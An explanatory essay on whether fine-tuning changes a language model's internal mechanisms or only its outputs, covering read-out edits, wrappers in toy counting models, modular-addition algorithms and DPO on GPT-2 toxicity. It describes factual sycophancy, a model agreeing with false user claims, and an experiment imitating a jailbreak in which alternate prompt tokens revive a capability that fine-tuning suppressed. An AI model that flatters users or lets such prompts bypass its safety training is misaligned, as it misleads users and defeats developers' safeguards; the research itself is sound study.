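# Does a change in a language model's outputs mean that its internal reasoning has changed?

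## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Fine-tuning is the further training of a base model, a language model that has learned to predict text through pretraining on a very large body of it. Developers train the base model on a smaller, more selective set of examples until it follows instructions, refuses certain requests or writes in a certain style. The fine-tuned model then responds differently to the same prompts. Researchers and commentators often say that it also thinks differently, or has a different psychology. That claim is true by definition for some meanings of "thinks" but needs evidence for others.

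Suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "A spider is an insect, right?", and the chatbot answers "Yes". Its developers then fine-tune it on conversations in which the assistant corrects mistaken users. Given the same message, it now answers "No, a spider is an arachnid". Has its internal reasoning changed, or only its answer?

The case is an ordinary example of factual sycophancy, a term from Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026). A model shows factual sycophancy when, because the user seems to believe a claim, it endorses that claim when it would otherwise reject it as false. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) lists several attempts to remove this behavior through training, including training on synthetic data that teaches models to resist pressure from users. Shapira et al. also point out that agreement does not imply that the model has come to judge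 the user's answer correct. So the "Yes" before fine-tuning and the "No" after it are both ambiguous about what the model judges to be true.

In its weakest form, the claim is that if a model does something different, something inside it must be different. *Fine Tuning Lora*, an audio lesson from Inside the Black Box, disputes this everyday assumption. Read literally, it is close to trivial and needs no experiment. The text and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) together fix the probabilities that the model computes. Different probabilities for the same text therefore require different weights, and at least one number computed along the way must differ, even if it is only the last. It does not follow that the model's reasoning must be different.

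In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) made a much stronger claim about reinforcement learning. He argued that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and that the loss signals in other kinds of training also deform its cognition. He was not certain that this picture was right, and he had not yet tried to analyse training that starts from a pretrained language model. In November 2022 he also withdrew a statement that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, because this is not true in general of the algorithms he had in mind. In the corrected text, he says that training uses reward to make certain actions more likely in certain situations, and that reward therefore chisels cognitive grooves. But making an action more likely is a change in outputs, and whether it implies a change in cognition is the question in dispute.

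A similar gap appears in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of models fine-tuned to show patterns that resemble psychiatric symptoms. It claims that the training changed more than the model's outputs in specific contexts and shifted its "priors", its baseline for interpreting the world. But the same discussion describes the change as a persistent shift in output distributions. In some senses of "psychology", a psychological change is nothing more than such a shift.

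### From text to next-token probabilities

Testing the claim requires some idea of how a language model computes its outputs. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes how they work. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, in a table called the embedding matrix. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

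Each layer adds two vectors to the vector h at each position, so that it becomes h + a + f. The layer's attention heads produce a, and its feed-forward network, usually called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), produces f. An attention head moves information between positions. For a given position, it compares a "query" vector computed there with "key" vectors from that position and all earlier ones, converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the "value" vectors from the same positions. An MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts. In the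 spider message, heads might carry information about "spider" and "insect" forward to the last position, and an MLP might supply the fact that spiders are arachnids.

Every component adds to the same stream, so the final vector at a position is the embedding plus everything the layers have added. This makes it easier to work out what each component contributed.

In the last step, the read-out, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and scales them to add up to one. If "Yes" scores 2 and "No" scores 1, and we ignore the rest of the vocabulary, "Yes" gets a probability of about 73% and "No" about 27%. Swapping the two scores swaps the probabilities, so a shift of one unit in each score is enough to reverse which answer is more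 likely.

"Output" will mean these probabilities for a given text. The words a user sees are sampled output. To produce them, the model draws a token from the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again. A written chain of thought, the working that many models produce before an answer, is therefore also sampled output. An activation is any number or vector that the network computes on the way to the probabilities.

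### What fine-tuning does to the weights

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one stage of training. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the fine-tuned checkpoint as θ = θ₀ + τ, where θ₀ is the base weights and τ is the change made by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning methods differ in the signal that determines τ.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) calls supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the most prevalent immediate step after pretraining. In SFT, developers supply demonstrations, such as the message about the spider together with a good reply, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make each token of the reply more probable given the text before it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies, such as a preferred "No, a spider is an arachnid" and a rejected "Yes, that's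 right". Training widens the gap between their log-probabilities, measured relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. The objective depends only on this gap, so the two replies can both become less probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model samples its own replies, a scoring procedure gives each a number, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring replies more probable and those of low-scoring replies less probable.

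A low-rank adapter (LoRA) determines which numbers training can change, and developers can combine it with SFT, DPO or RL. They freeze a weight matrix W and train two thin matrices B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, full fine-tuning can adjust about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536, or 1/256 as many. The correction BA depends on at most eight directions in the layer's input and changes at most eight directions in its output. Such a small change may still alter how the model works, because nonlinear layers process whatever the adapter adds.

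In their standard forms, these objectives are defined by token probabilities or scores for sampled text, not by the model's internal computation. Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that locally improves the objective. Many different internal changes could turn "Yes" into "No", and the objective does not specify which of them training will produce.

### Levels at which to describe a path

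People who disagree about whether a model's "reasoning path" has changed may be describing the path at different levels of detail. The most detailed description lists all the activations, which are the numbers the model computes at each layer and position. By that standard, almost any change to an early layer creates a new path, because even a difference in the sixth decimal place carries through the residual stream to later layers.

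A coarser description names only the components that causally affect some behaviour. Interpretability researchers call these components and the connections between them a circuit. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the model's computational graph whose nodes are components (or features in the activations) and whose edges are the flow of information between them. Rai and colleagues give an example from a toy model. The text reads "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", with "Dursley" split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". At the earlier "urs", one attention head stores the information that the previous token was "D". When the model reaches the second "D", another head uses that information to make "urs" more likely as the next token.

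An even coarser description gives only the algorithm that these components carry out, which is to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Two other heads, in other layers, could carry out the same algorithm, so the activations and even the set of components can change while the algorithm stays the same. A change in the algorithm, however, always involves a change in activations somewhere.

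The vision scientist David Marr drew a related distinction between the problem a system solves, the way it solves it, and the physical implementation of that solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that much of the confusion over whether separate networks learn the same solution comes from comparisons that ignore these levels. Activations and circuits correspond roughly to Marr's level of implementation, and the algorithm to the way the system solves its problem. However, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, so a clear answer about the algorithm may not always be available.

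### Read-out, use and mechanism

We use "mechanism" to mean the set of components that cause a behaviour and the steps they carry out. With this definition, we can distinguish three possibilities in the spider case.

In a read-out change, only the last step differs. The final vector at the end of the spider message is the same as before training, but the unembedding matrix now converts it into a high score for "No". *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) includes an idealised version of this, in which a fixed encoder turns the context x into a vector φ(x), a matrix W turns that vector into scores Wφ(x), and fine-tuning adjusts only W. Two contexts with the same φ therefore receive the same probabilities for any W. For a read-out change to teach the chatbot to contradict users only when they are wrong, its final vector must already distinguish wrong users from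 right ones. Otherwise, the new W would make "No" more likely for both.

Engineers can intervene at this last step without training any of the model's weights. *HeadEdit* (2026) corrects behaviour through the frozen unembedding matrix, and the correction depends on the current hidden state. Fine-tuning usually changes weights in many layers, and a change to the read-out alone is a limiting case, so the practical question is how much of the new behaviour comes from the last step.

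In a change of use, a mechanism that the earlier checkpoint already had is active in different cases or to a different degree. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) hypothesizes that a model must suppress its "knowledge" of the correct answer to give a sycophantic one. If that is true of the chatbot, the components that recall what a spider is were active all along, but a second set, which favours whatever the user has asserted, outweighed them. Fine-tuning would then only need to weaken the second set.

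In a change of mechanism, different steps produce the behaviour. Perhaps the earlier checkpoint never compared the user's claim with anything it could recall, and the fine-tuned one does. Or perhaps the new steps are much cruder, and any message that ends in "right?" now triggers "No" regardless of content. Both mechanisms would pass a test in which every user is mistaken, but a true claim, such as "A spider has eight legs, right?", would distinguish them. New prompts can't always distinguish mechanisms, because, as Barez and colleagues note, two models with identical input and output behaviour may still compute it in radically different ways.

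Separating changes of use from changes of mechanism requires a convention. Suppose training reduces the contribution of the deferential components to zero. The model then answers the spider message through different steps, which could count as a change of mechanism, but it has not acquired any new steps. The sensible rule is to call the change one of use if the earlier checkpoint already carried out the same steps on some other text, such as a neutral question about what kind of animal a spider is. *How does fine-tuning affect your model?* draws a similar distinction between entirely novel capabilities and the modulation of existing ones. Barez and colleagues define model diffing, the comparison of two models' internals, to include both features or circuits exclusive to one model and differences in how the models use the ones they share.

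### Instruments, and the need for identical text

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need tools that work on activations. One is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the text from a model's activations, such as whether the user's claim is false. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations carry that information in an easily readable form, though later layers may not use it.

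Activation patching tests whether a model uses a given activation to produce its output. The researcher runs the model on one text, replaces one activation with the corresponding one recorded from another run, and lets the computation continue. If the fine-tuned chatbot answers "No" about the spider, and swapping in one head's activation from "A beetle is an insect, right?" shifts the answer towards "Yes", then that head's activation has a causal effect on the answer.

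Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers address this difficulty with a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that learns to rebuild an activation vector as a sum of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. They then work out what a feature stands for by reading the passages that activate it most.

Each of these instruments produces numbers from a run on a particular text, and two checkpoints are comparable only on the same text. If each chatbot writes its own reply, one may begin with "Yes" and the other with "No". From that token on, the residual streams start from different embeddings, and the attention heads, which draw on every earlier position, read different keys and values. The activations would therefore differ even if the weights were identical, as they do when a single model samples "Yes" on one occasion and "No" on the next. A change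 to the read-out alone would also produce two different replies, with different activations after the first word, even though every step before the read-out had stayed the same.

The remedy is to feed both checkpoints the same prewritten text and record activations and probabilities at each position, without letting either checkpoint generate text. A shared prompt is enough for comparing positions within the prompt, but comparing later positions requires an identical reply as well. The comparison is worth repeating with a reply from each checkpoint, because a sentence that is likely under one may be unlikely under the other.

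Fixed text also lets researchers ask where in a conversation the difference arises. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) ask whether fine-tuned behaviour arises only while the model generates its answer, or whether the model already processes the earlier tokens differently and attention carries the effect forward. For the chatbot, the difference could be present by the time it has read "insect", or could appear only when it is about to answer.

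## Proofs and small models whose mechanism is known

In a trivial sense, a change in a language model's outputs does mean that its interior has changed. If two checkpoints read the same text and have the same final vector h and the same unembedding matrix W, both compute softmax(Wh) and their output probabilities are equal. So if those probabilities differ, h, W or both must differ.

The converse does not hold, because a model's internal values can change without changing its outputs, even at the last step. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged.

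It also applies only when "outputs" means probabilities. Sampled output can differ even when nothing in the model has changed. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.73 and "No" has 0.27, two independent draws disagree about 39% of the time. Temperature, a setting outside the weights, also changes the sampling probabilities, because the sampler divides the logits by it before applying softmax. With logits of 2 for "Yes" and 1 for "No", a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of "Yes" to 88%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 62%. A difference between a single reply from before fine-tuning and a single reply from after it may come only from a different random seed.

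### A changed answer from unchanged steps

The strong reading is that a changed output always requires a change in the reasoning that led up to it. One counterexample is enough to refute this claim.

For the spider message, logits of 2.0 for "Yes" and 1.0 for "No" gave "Yes" a probability of 0.73. If an engineer adds 2.0 to the logit for "No" at the read-out, the logits become 2.0 and 3.0, and "No" has a probability of 0.73 instead. This edit changes only how the final vector is converted into a word, so that vector and every activation before it stay the same. The model still runs the same steps, whether those retrieve the fact that spiders are arachnids or favor agreement with the user.

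A change in the weights can do the same thing. Adding the vector 2h/(h·h) to the row of W that scores "No" raises that score on this text by exactly 2.0, the dot product of the added vector with h. On another text, with final vector k, the edit adds 2(h·k)/(h·h) to the score. The answer therefore also changes to "No" on any text whose final vector points in a similar direction, which may well include true claims such as "A spider has eight legs, right?"

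The strong reading is a substantive claim only if "reasoning" means something that can stay the same while the output changes. A defender could reply that the read-out is itself part of the reasoning, but then every change in output would count as a change in reasoning by definition, which makes the claim trivial.

### Changed weights with the same function

The converse fails as well, since the inside of a network can change while its behaviour doesn't. Consider an MLP whose hidden neurons are numbered j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Neuron j multiplies the input x by its incoming weights w_j, adds a bias b_j and applies a nonlinear function σ. The layer multiplies each result by that neuron's outgoing weights a_j and adds everything up:

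Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x + b_j)

If neurons 1 and 2 are swapped along with all their weights, the sum contains the same terms in a different order. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes this permutation symmetry for a hidden layer of any width. Three neurons can be ordered in six ways, and comparing the weight matrices entry by entry would show differences among these orderings even though they all compute the same function.

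Neurons in a ReLU network can also be rescaled without changing the network's outputs. The ReLU function leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so doubling its input doubles its output. If a neuron's incoming weights and bias double and its outgoing weights halve, its activation doubles but its effect on the rest of the network stays the same. According to *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), it is not known when reordering and rescaling are the only such symmetries, but the paper's results suggest that others become more likely as networks get deeper.

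These symmetries matter most when comparing networks that started from different random weights. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and changes them in small steps, so neuron 700 in the base model will usually correspond to neuron 700 in the fine-tuned one. Few people would call a reordering of neurons a change in reasoning. A more interesting case would be two networks that reach the same answers by different steps.

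### Two ways to add on a clock face

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found such a case in networks that do modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. A clock face uses 12, so 10 plus 3 gives 1, and their networks used 59.

Two of the algorithms they found begin by representing each number as a point on a circle. The "Clock" algorithm then adds the angles. On a clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. Their sum is 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30 degrees, which is the position of 1. To add angles this way, the network must multiply the coordinates of one point by those of the other, which its attention mechanism makes possible.

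The "Pizza" algorithm averages the two points instead. On the clock face, the average of 1 and 3 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 2. The average of 0 and 4 lies in the same direction but closer to the centre. The average of 6 and 10 lies on the opposite side, in the direction of 8. All three pairs add up to 4 (6 plus 10 is 16, or 4 on a clock), and all three averages lie on a single line through the centre. The network only has to identify which line the average is on, and it can do this using absolute values, which ReLU layers compute easily.

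Averaging loses the sum when two numbers sit opposite each other on the circle, because every such pair averages to the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same average as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite are still hard to tell apart. The networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the main Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

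For a single circle, with w setting the spacing of the numbers, the score that each algorithm gives to a candidate answer c is:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum, but the Pizza score has an additional factor that is smaller when the two inputs are farther apart on the circle. On the clock face, the Pizza score for the correct answer is 0.87 for 1 plus 3 and 0.5 for 0 plus 4, while the Clock score is 1 for both.

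This factor gives one way to tell which algorithm a network has learned. Zhong and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the score for the correct answer varies independently of the distance between the inputs. Their main Pizza network scored 0.17 and their main Clock network 0.85. They also compared how the scores respond to small changes in each input's embedding. Averaging treats the two inputs alike, so the responses should match, whereas multiplication generally makes them differ. The average similarity was 99.37% for the Pizza network and 33.36% for the Clock network.

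The Pizza network had constant attention, which gave every position the same weight, while the Clock network had ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with settings in between and saw a sharp switch from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. In wider networks, the switch came at a higher share. All the networks in this comparison reached 100% accuracy on validation data, so an accuracy test could not have distinguished them. The comparison covered only networks with circular embeddings. Of all the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy, 34.31% had such embeddings. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of those for later.

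The Clock and Pizza example shows that identical answers can come from different steps. The two networks' exact probabilities differ, however, so they don't compute the same function, as they would if they differed only in the order of their neurons. Each network also learned from scratch, so the example doesn't show that fine-tuning would turn one algorithm into the other.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, however, argues that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets a large calculation be split into smaller ones. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. In the networks, each neuron responds to a group of possible answers that are close together by that neuron's own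 measure of distance, and the output layer combines the groups until one answer stands out. The paper compares Clock and Pizza to different implementations of breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of points, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the points in a linked list or a queue. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly hypothesises that the networks all approximate one geometric map, from a pair of points on circles to a single point on a circle, but pass through different intermediate representations.

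Neither paper denies that the intermediate steps differ. Clock and Pizza are different mechanisms, since Clock multiplies coordinates and Pizza averages them. At a more abstract level they are the same, because both narrow down the answer by combining several partial clues.

### Capabilities and wrappers

None of this involves fine-tuning. The ideal experiment on fine-tuning would start with a model whose mechanism is already known, fine-tune it, and see what happened to the mechanism. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) did this with small models in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. A shorter account appeared as *How does fine-tuning affect your model?*.

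To define a capability, they divide an input into a part that identifies the task, such as "count the a's", and a part that supplies the data, such as a string of letters. A capability is a function f that maps the data to the right result. A model has it if, for every input that calls for that task, a linear read-out at some layer yields f of the data. The result must therefore be easy to extract from somewhere inside the model, but the model's final answer may differ. The definition also restricts the capability to a range of inputs, so an 8-bit adder counts as able to add even though it fails on numbers that need more than 8 bits.

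The second definition concerns how fine-tuning can use an existing capability, f. Suppose that fine-tuning can add a transformation g so that g(f) gives the right answer on every fine-tuning example. The capability is strongly relevant to the new task if g(f) is also right on the whole range of inputs that those examples represent, and weakly relevant if it is right only on the examples themselves. Jain and colleagues give the example of continuing a film review in the same spirit. Recognising sentiment is strongly relevant to this task, while spotting negative words is weakly relevant because it often gives the right answer but fails on "definitely not bad".

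Suppose a model can count the a's in a string, and its developers fine-tune it to count the b's, but every training string has exactly 2 more b's than a's. The rule "count the a's and add 2" correctly gives 5 for a string with 3 a's and 5 b's, but it also gives 5 for a string with 3 a's and 3 b's, where the answer is 3. Here f is counting the a's and g is adding 2. Counting the b's and using this rule both fit the training data perfectly, so the training objective does not favour actually counting the b's.

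Jain and colleagues call g a wrapper when they can locate it in specific components, typically in the later half of the model. They call the capability "revived" if removing the wrapper, or training the model to forget it, restores performance on the original task.

### A model compiled from a program

The researchers compiled their first set of models instead of training them on the original task. They used Tracr, a software library that translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, so they know the mechanism from the program they wrote. Their counting program marks every "a" in the string, selects the marked positions and counts them. The compiled model has three blocks, each with a single attention head and an MLP, and it attends to the a's.

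Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned this model to count b's. They varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and the share of training strings in which the count of b's differed from the count of a's by a fixed offset. They tested the fine-tuned models on strings with and without this offset.

At a learning rate of 0.01, a model trained only on strings with the offset counted b's correctly in 98.3% of test strings with the offset and 0.2% of those without it, because it had learned only the shortcut. A model trained at the same rate on strings without the offset counted correctly in 96.3% of test strings with the offset and 98.8% of those without it. The two models would look much the same if tested only on strings with the offset.

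The two models differed in their attention patterns. The model trained with the offset still attended to the a's, although its task was now to count b's, while the model trained without it had begun to attend to the b's as well. At a rate of 0.001, the attention never moved to the b's. Training with the offset still produced the shortcut, with 94.3% accuracy on strings that had the offset, but training without it produced a model that counted b's correctly in only 27.2% of ordinary strings.

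In the models that had learned the shortcut, the wrapper could be very small. Setting a single weight to zero raised accuracy at counting a's by more than 60 percentage points. Jain and colleagues checked the distribution of answers and found that the model still gave a variety of counts, so the gain was not an accident of giving one common answer to every input.

### Models that learned to count

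Because compiled weights are unusually tidy, Jain and colleagues also studied a second set of models that learned their capabilities through training. They generated strings from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules for repeatedly replacing symbols with other symbols according to fixed probabilities. They trained transformers with about 3 million parameters to perform five tasks on these strings, such as counting a letter or finding where it occurs. Special tokens at the start of each string specified the task and the letter.

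With this set-up, the researchers could control what the model was able to do before fine-tuning. In one version, 50% of the letters the model had to process in pretraining were a's and 30% were b's, so it learned to handle both. In another, 99.9% were a's and 0.1% were b's, and this second model counted a's almost perfectly but b's with 27.1% accuracy. Each model was then fine-tuned to count b's. The strings with an offset always had one more b than a's.

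The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of four models after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning at a hundredth of the peak pretraining learning rate.

| b's in pretraining | Fine-tuning strings | Counting a's, no offset in test | Counting b's, no offset in test | Counting b's, offset in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common (30%) | No offset | 97.5 | 100 | 95.4 |
| Common (30%) | All with offset | 41.2 | 19.6 | 100 |
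| Rare (0.1%) | No offset | 10.2 | 99.8 | 79.7 |
| Rare (0.1%) | All with offset | 17.5 | 0 | 100 |

Where the model could already count b's and the data contained no shortcut, fine-tuning left its ability to count a's nearly intact. In the second row, the model counted b's with 99.9% accuracy before being fine-tuned on that same task. Yet after training on strings that all had the offset, it was right on only 19.6% of ordinary strings. A model can therefore have the right mechanism and still adopt a shortcut that works on all its training data. When only 80% of the training strings had the offset, the same kind of model counted b's perfectly on ordinary strings.

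Going by these answers, the two models with rare b's had largely lost the ability to count a's. Jain and colleagues tested in three ways whether the ability was really gone.

They first tried pruning, removing the neurons that they calculated did most to raise the error on counting a's. In models that had learned from rare b's at a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the ability to count a's, while the ability to do the new task fell. They used the original task to choose the neurons, so the search was guided. But pruning can only delete neurons, and deleting so few is unlikely to create a counter that wasn't already there.

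The second was probing, in which they trained a linear probe on the output of each block to predict the number of a's. In most settings, the probe was about as accurate on the fine-tuned model as on the original, and its accuracy rose through the layers in a similar pattern. Accuracy dropped clearly only when b's had been rare and the learning rate was the larger of the two they compared. A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the count, but their definition of a capability does not require the model to use it.

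In the third test, reverse fine-tuning, they trained the model to count a's again and measured how many steps it took. Models with a strongly relevant capability recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those with a weakly relevant one took about 3,000. The baseline, a model that had learned to count b's in pretraining, needed 4,500 steps and a larger learning rate to learn to count a's. The difference from the baseline is large for strongly relevant capabilities but modest for weakly relevant ones, where it would be weak evidence without the pruning and probing results.

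Jain and colleagues also tried to remove the capability on purpose by training models to give the number of b's when asked for the number of a's. Reverse fine-tuning restored the correct answer about as quickly as before, and probes could still decode the number of a's from the activations.

Another experiment imitated a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. During pretraining, three tokens could mean "count". One appeared with requests for every letter, and the other two only with requests to count a's. Fine-tuning then taught the model to count b's, using only the first token. Afterwards, the model failed to count a's when the request used that token but counted them perfectly when it used either of the others, provided that b's had been common enough in pretraining. Even when the model failed, a probe could recover the number of a's around the middle layers.

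That result fits a change of use. The old steps still run, but the model now uses them to answer only some prompts. The wrapper is harder to classify. It adds 2 to the count of a's, which is a new step, so strictly speaking the mechanism has changed. But nearly all of the mechanism is old, and the new step is a small operation on the old result. It isn't a read-out change either, because the wrapper sits in the later blocks and not in the unembedding matrix. When Jain and colleagues write that fine-tuning "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities", their claim is about what survives fine-tuning, so it is compatible with fine-tuning having added a step.

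### Stories without twists

Jain and colleagues also checked their results on models that write children's stories, since counting letters is far from ordinary language. They trained 91-million-parameter models on TinyStories, a collection of stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with instructions that specify features such as dialogue, foreshadowing or a plot twist. They then tried to use further training to remove the models' ability to write twists.

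They did this in three ways. The simplest was to fine-tune on stories without twists. The second also relabelled stories that contained foreshadowing, so that their instructions asked for a twist. The third added requests for a twist to stories that had none, which taught the model to ignore the request. They then measured how fast the ability returned under reverse fine-tuning on stories with twists, using a model that had never seen a twist in pretraining as a control.

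After 30 steps, between 44% and 88% of the fine-tuned models' stories had a twist, depending on the method and learning rate, compared with 31% of the control's. The control took 3,000 steps to reach 81%. Probes on the fine-tuned models' activations could detect whether a story had a twist nearly as well as before fine-tuning, and much better than probes on the control's activations.

The percentages are not fully comparable, because some of the models were still writing twists before reverse fine-tuning began, one of them in 69% of its stories. The fairest comparison is between the control and the models that had learned to ignore requests for a twist, since both started at 12%. At one learning rate, these models rose to 56% after 30 steps and 69% after 300, while the control rose to 31% and 44%. Their advantage over the control is still real, but smaller than it first appears. The percentages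 are also noisy. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 model with 92% accuracy judged which stories had twists, and nearly all the figures are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each may rest on only 16 stories.

### When fine-tuning reached further

Even in these models, fine-tuning sometimes caused a deeper change than a wrapper, and the clearest reason was a high learning rate. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the compiled counter at a learning rate of 0.1, ten times the rate at which wrappers had been easy to find, the original attention pattern became distorted, and gentle reverse fine-tuning did not restore the model's ability to count a's. Trained on strings without the offset, that model counted b's perfectly, and the researchers conclude that it had learned a different capability instead of reusing the old one.

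Another compiled model shows both outcomes on a single task. It finds the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting the letters in its first block and reading off the required position in its third. The model was then fine-tuned to find a letter at a different position in the sorted order. Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.0001 changed only the reading step, and accuracy reached 91.1% on ordinary strings. At 0.1, accuracy reached 99.3%, but fine-tuning distorted the attention pattern that did the sorting. These accuracy scores don't show that only the first model kept its old method.

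The effect of fine-tuning also depended on what the model could already do. When b's had been rare in pretraining and the fine-tuning data offered no shortcut, the model had little existing ability for a wrapper to build on. It had to learn to count b's largely from scratch, and its accuracy on a's fell to 10.2% as it did so. With a learning rate ten times smaller, it counted neither well, with accuracies of 51.8% for b's and 29% for a's. This is roughly what one would expect if small training steps can redirect an existing mechanism but cannot easily build a new one.

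The wrapper result therefore holds best when the learning rate is low and the model already has a capability close to the one the task needs. Jain and colleagues restrict their claim to fine-tuning with a smaller dataset than in pretraining and a learning rate that is often one to three orders of magnitude lower. They argue that a large language model will rarely lack any capability relevant to a new task, because its pretraining data is so broad. That is plausible for politeness, refusals or correcting mistaken users, but less obviously true of long training on problems that the base model cannot solve.

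### From toy models to language models

These toy models prove that a large change in behaviour can leave the old computation almost untouched, but they don't establish how often this happens in language models. The counting task has one correct algorithm and one planted shortcut, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that real capabilities will not fit their definition as neatly. In a model with billions of parameters, correcting mistaken users may involve hundreds of partly overlapping mechanisms, and training may affect each one differently.

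Some evidence from larger models points in the same direction. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 study of entity tracking by Prakash and colleagues, which found existing mechanisms still at work after fine-tuning. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) examined the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2 model families. It identified the channels, or individual positions in the activation vectors, whose values differed most after fine-tuning, and compared them across several fine-tuned models with a common base. For a given ability, such as mathematics in a particular language, the channels largely overlapped. The paper concludes that fine-tuning mostly reuses and reweights channels that the base model already had. But shared channels show only where the activity is. A fine-tuned model could carry out new steps in the same places, as the compiled model did when it kept its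 position in the network and changed what it attended to.

*HyperRepair* (2026) offers evidence on whether abilities that seem lost after fine-tuning are still there. It freezes the fine-tuned model's weights and adds a small side network that corrects the activations. On average, the repaired models reached 93.4% of the base models' scores on general benchmarks and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' scores in their specialist domains. Since a light correction can restore that much, much of the machinery for general tasks probably survived fine-tuning. This evidence is weaker than recovery through pruning would be, because pruning only removes parameters. The side network adds parameters produced by a second network that learned from repairs to other models, and some of the recovered ability may come from those additions.

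## Comparing weights and activations before and after training

The simplest way to compare two checkpoints is to subtract one set of weights from the other, but the size of the difference is a poor guide to its effect. The weight edit that turned "Yes" into "No" on the spider message added 2h/(h·h) to one row of the unembedding matrix. If the final vector h has 4,096 entries and a length of 100, this edit reverses the answer by changing each entry of the row by only about 0.0003. Reordering the neurons of an MLP changes nearly every entry of two matrices but has no effect on the outputs. Researchers can't learn anything about mechanism from a difference in weights unless they also know what the changed weights do.

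### Toxic text in GPT-2, before and after DPO

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) tried to work out how DPO can largely stop GPT-2 medium, a small language model, from continuing some prompts with insults and obscenities.

They call an MLP neuron's incoming weights its key vector, k, and its outgoing weights its value vector, v. The neuron adds v to the residual stream in proportion to its activation, m, which depends on how well the stream matches k. Multiplying v by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens the neuron makes more likely.

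To find neurons that promote toxic words, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe that told toxic comments from harmless ones with 94% accuracy. They then picked out the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. The closest of these promoted swear words and insults. The researchers also ran the model on 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic replies, and an automated classifier gave the replies an average toxicity of 0.453. When they subtracted just one of these value vectors from the residual stream at the last layer, the average fell to 0.305.

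DPO lowered the model's toxicity score to 0.208, but the weights changed very little. Every set of parameters, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version (a value of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). Two vectors of equal length can have a similarity of 0.99 and still differ by 14% of that length, but the toxic vectors were clearly still there after training.

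Lee and colleagues found that after DPO training, GPT-2 activated its toxic neurons less strongly. Small changes in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the residual stream, away from the toxic neurons' keys. Much of this shift came from neurons that are nominally inactive. GPT-2's nonlinear function gives these neurons a slightly negative activation instead of zero, so when training moves a neuron's value vector in one direction, the residual stream shifts slightly in the opposite direction. Thousands of these shifts make a noticeable difference, although no single weight has changed much. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the model's ability to produce toxic text rather than removing it.

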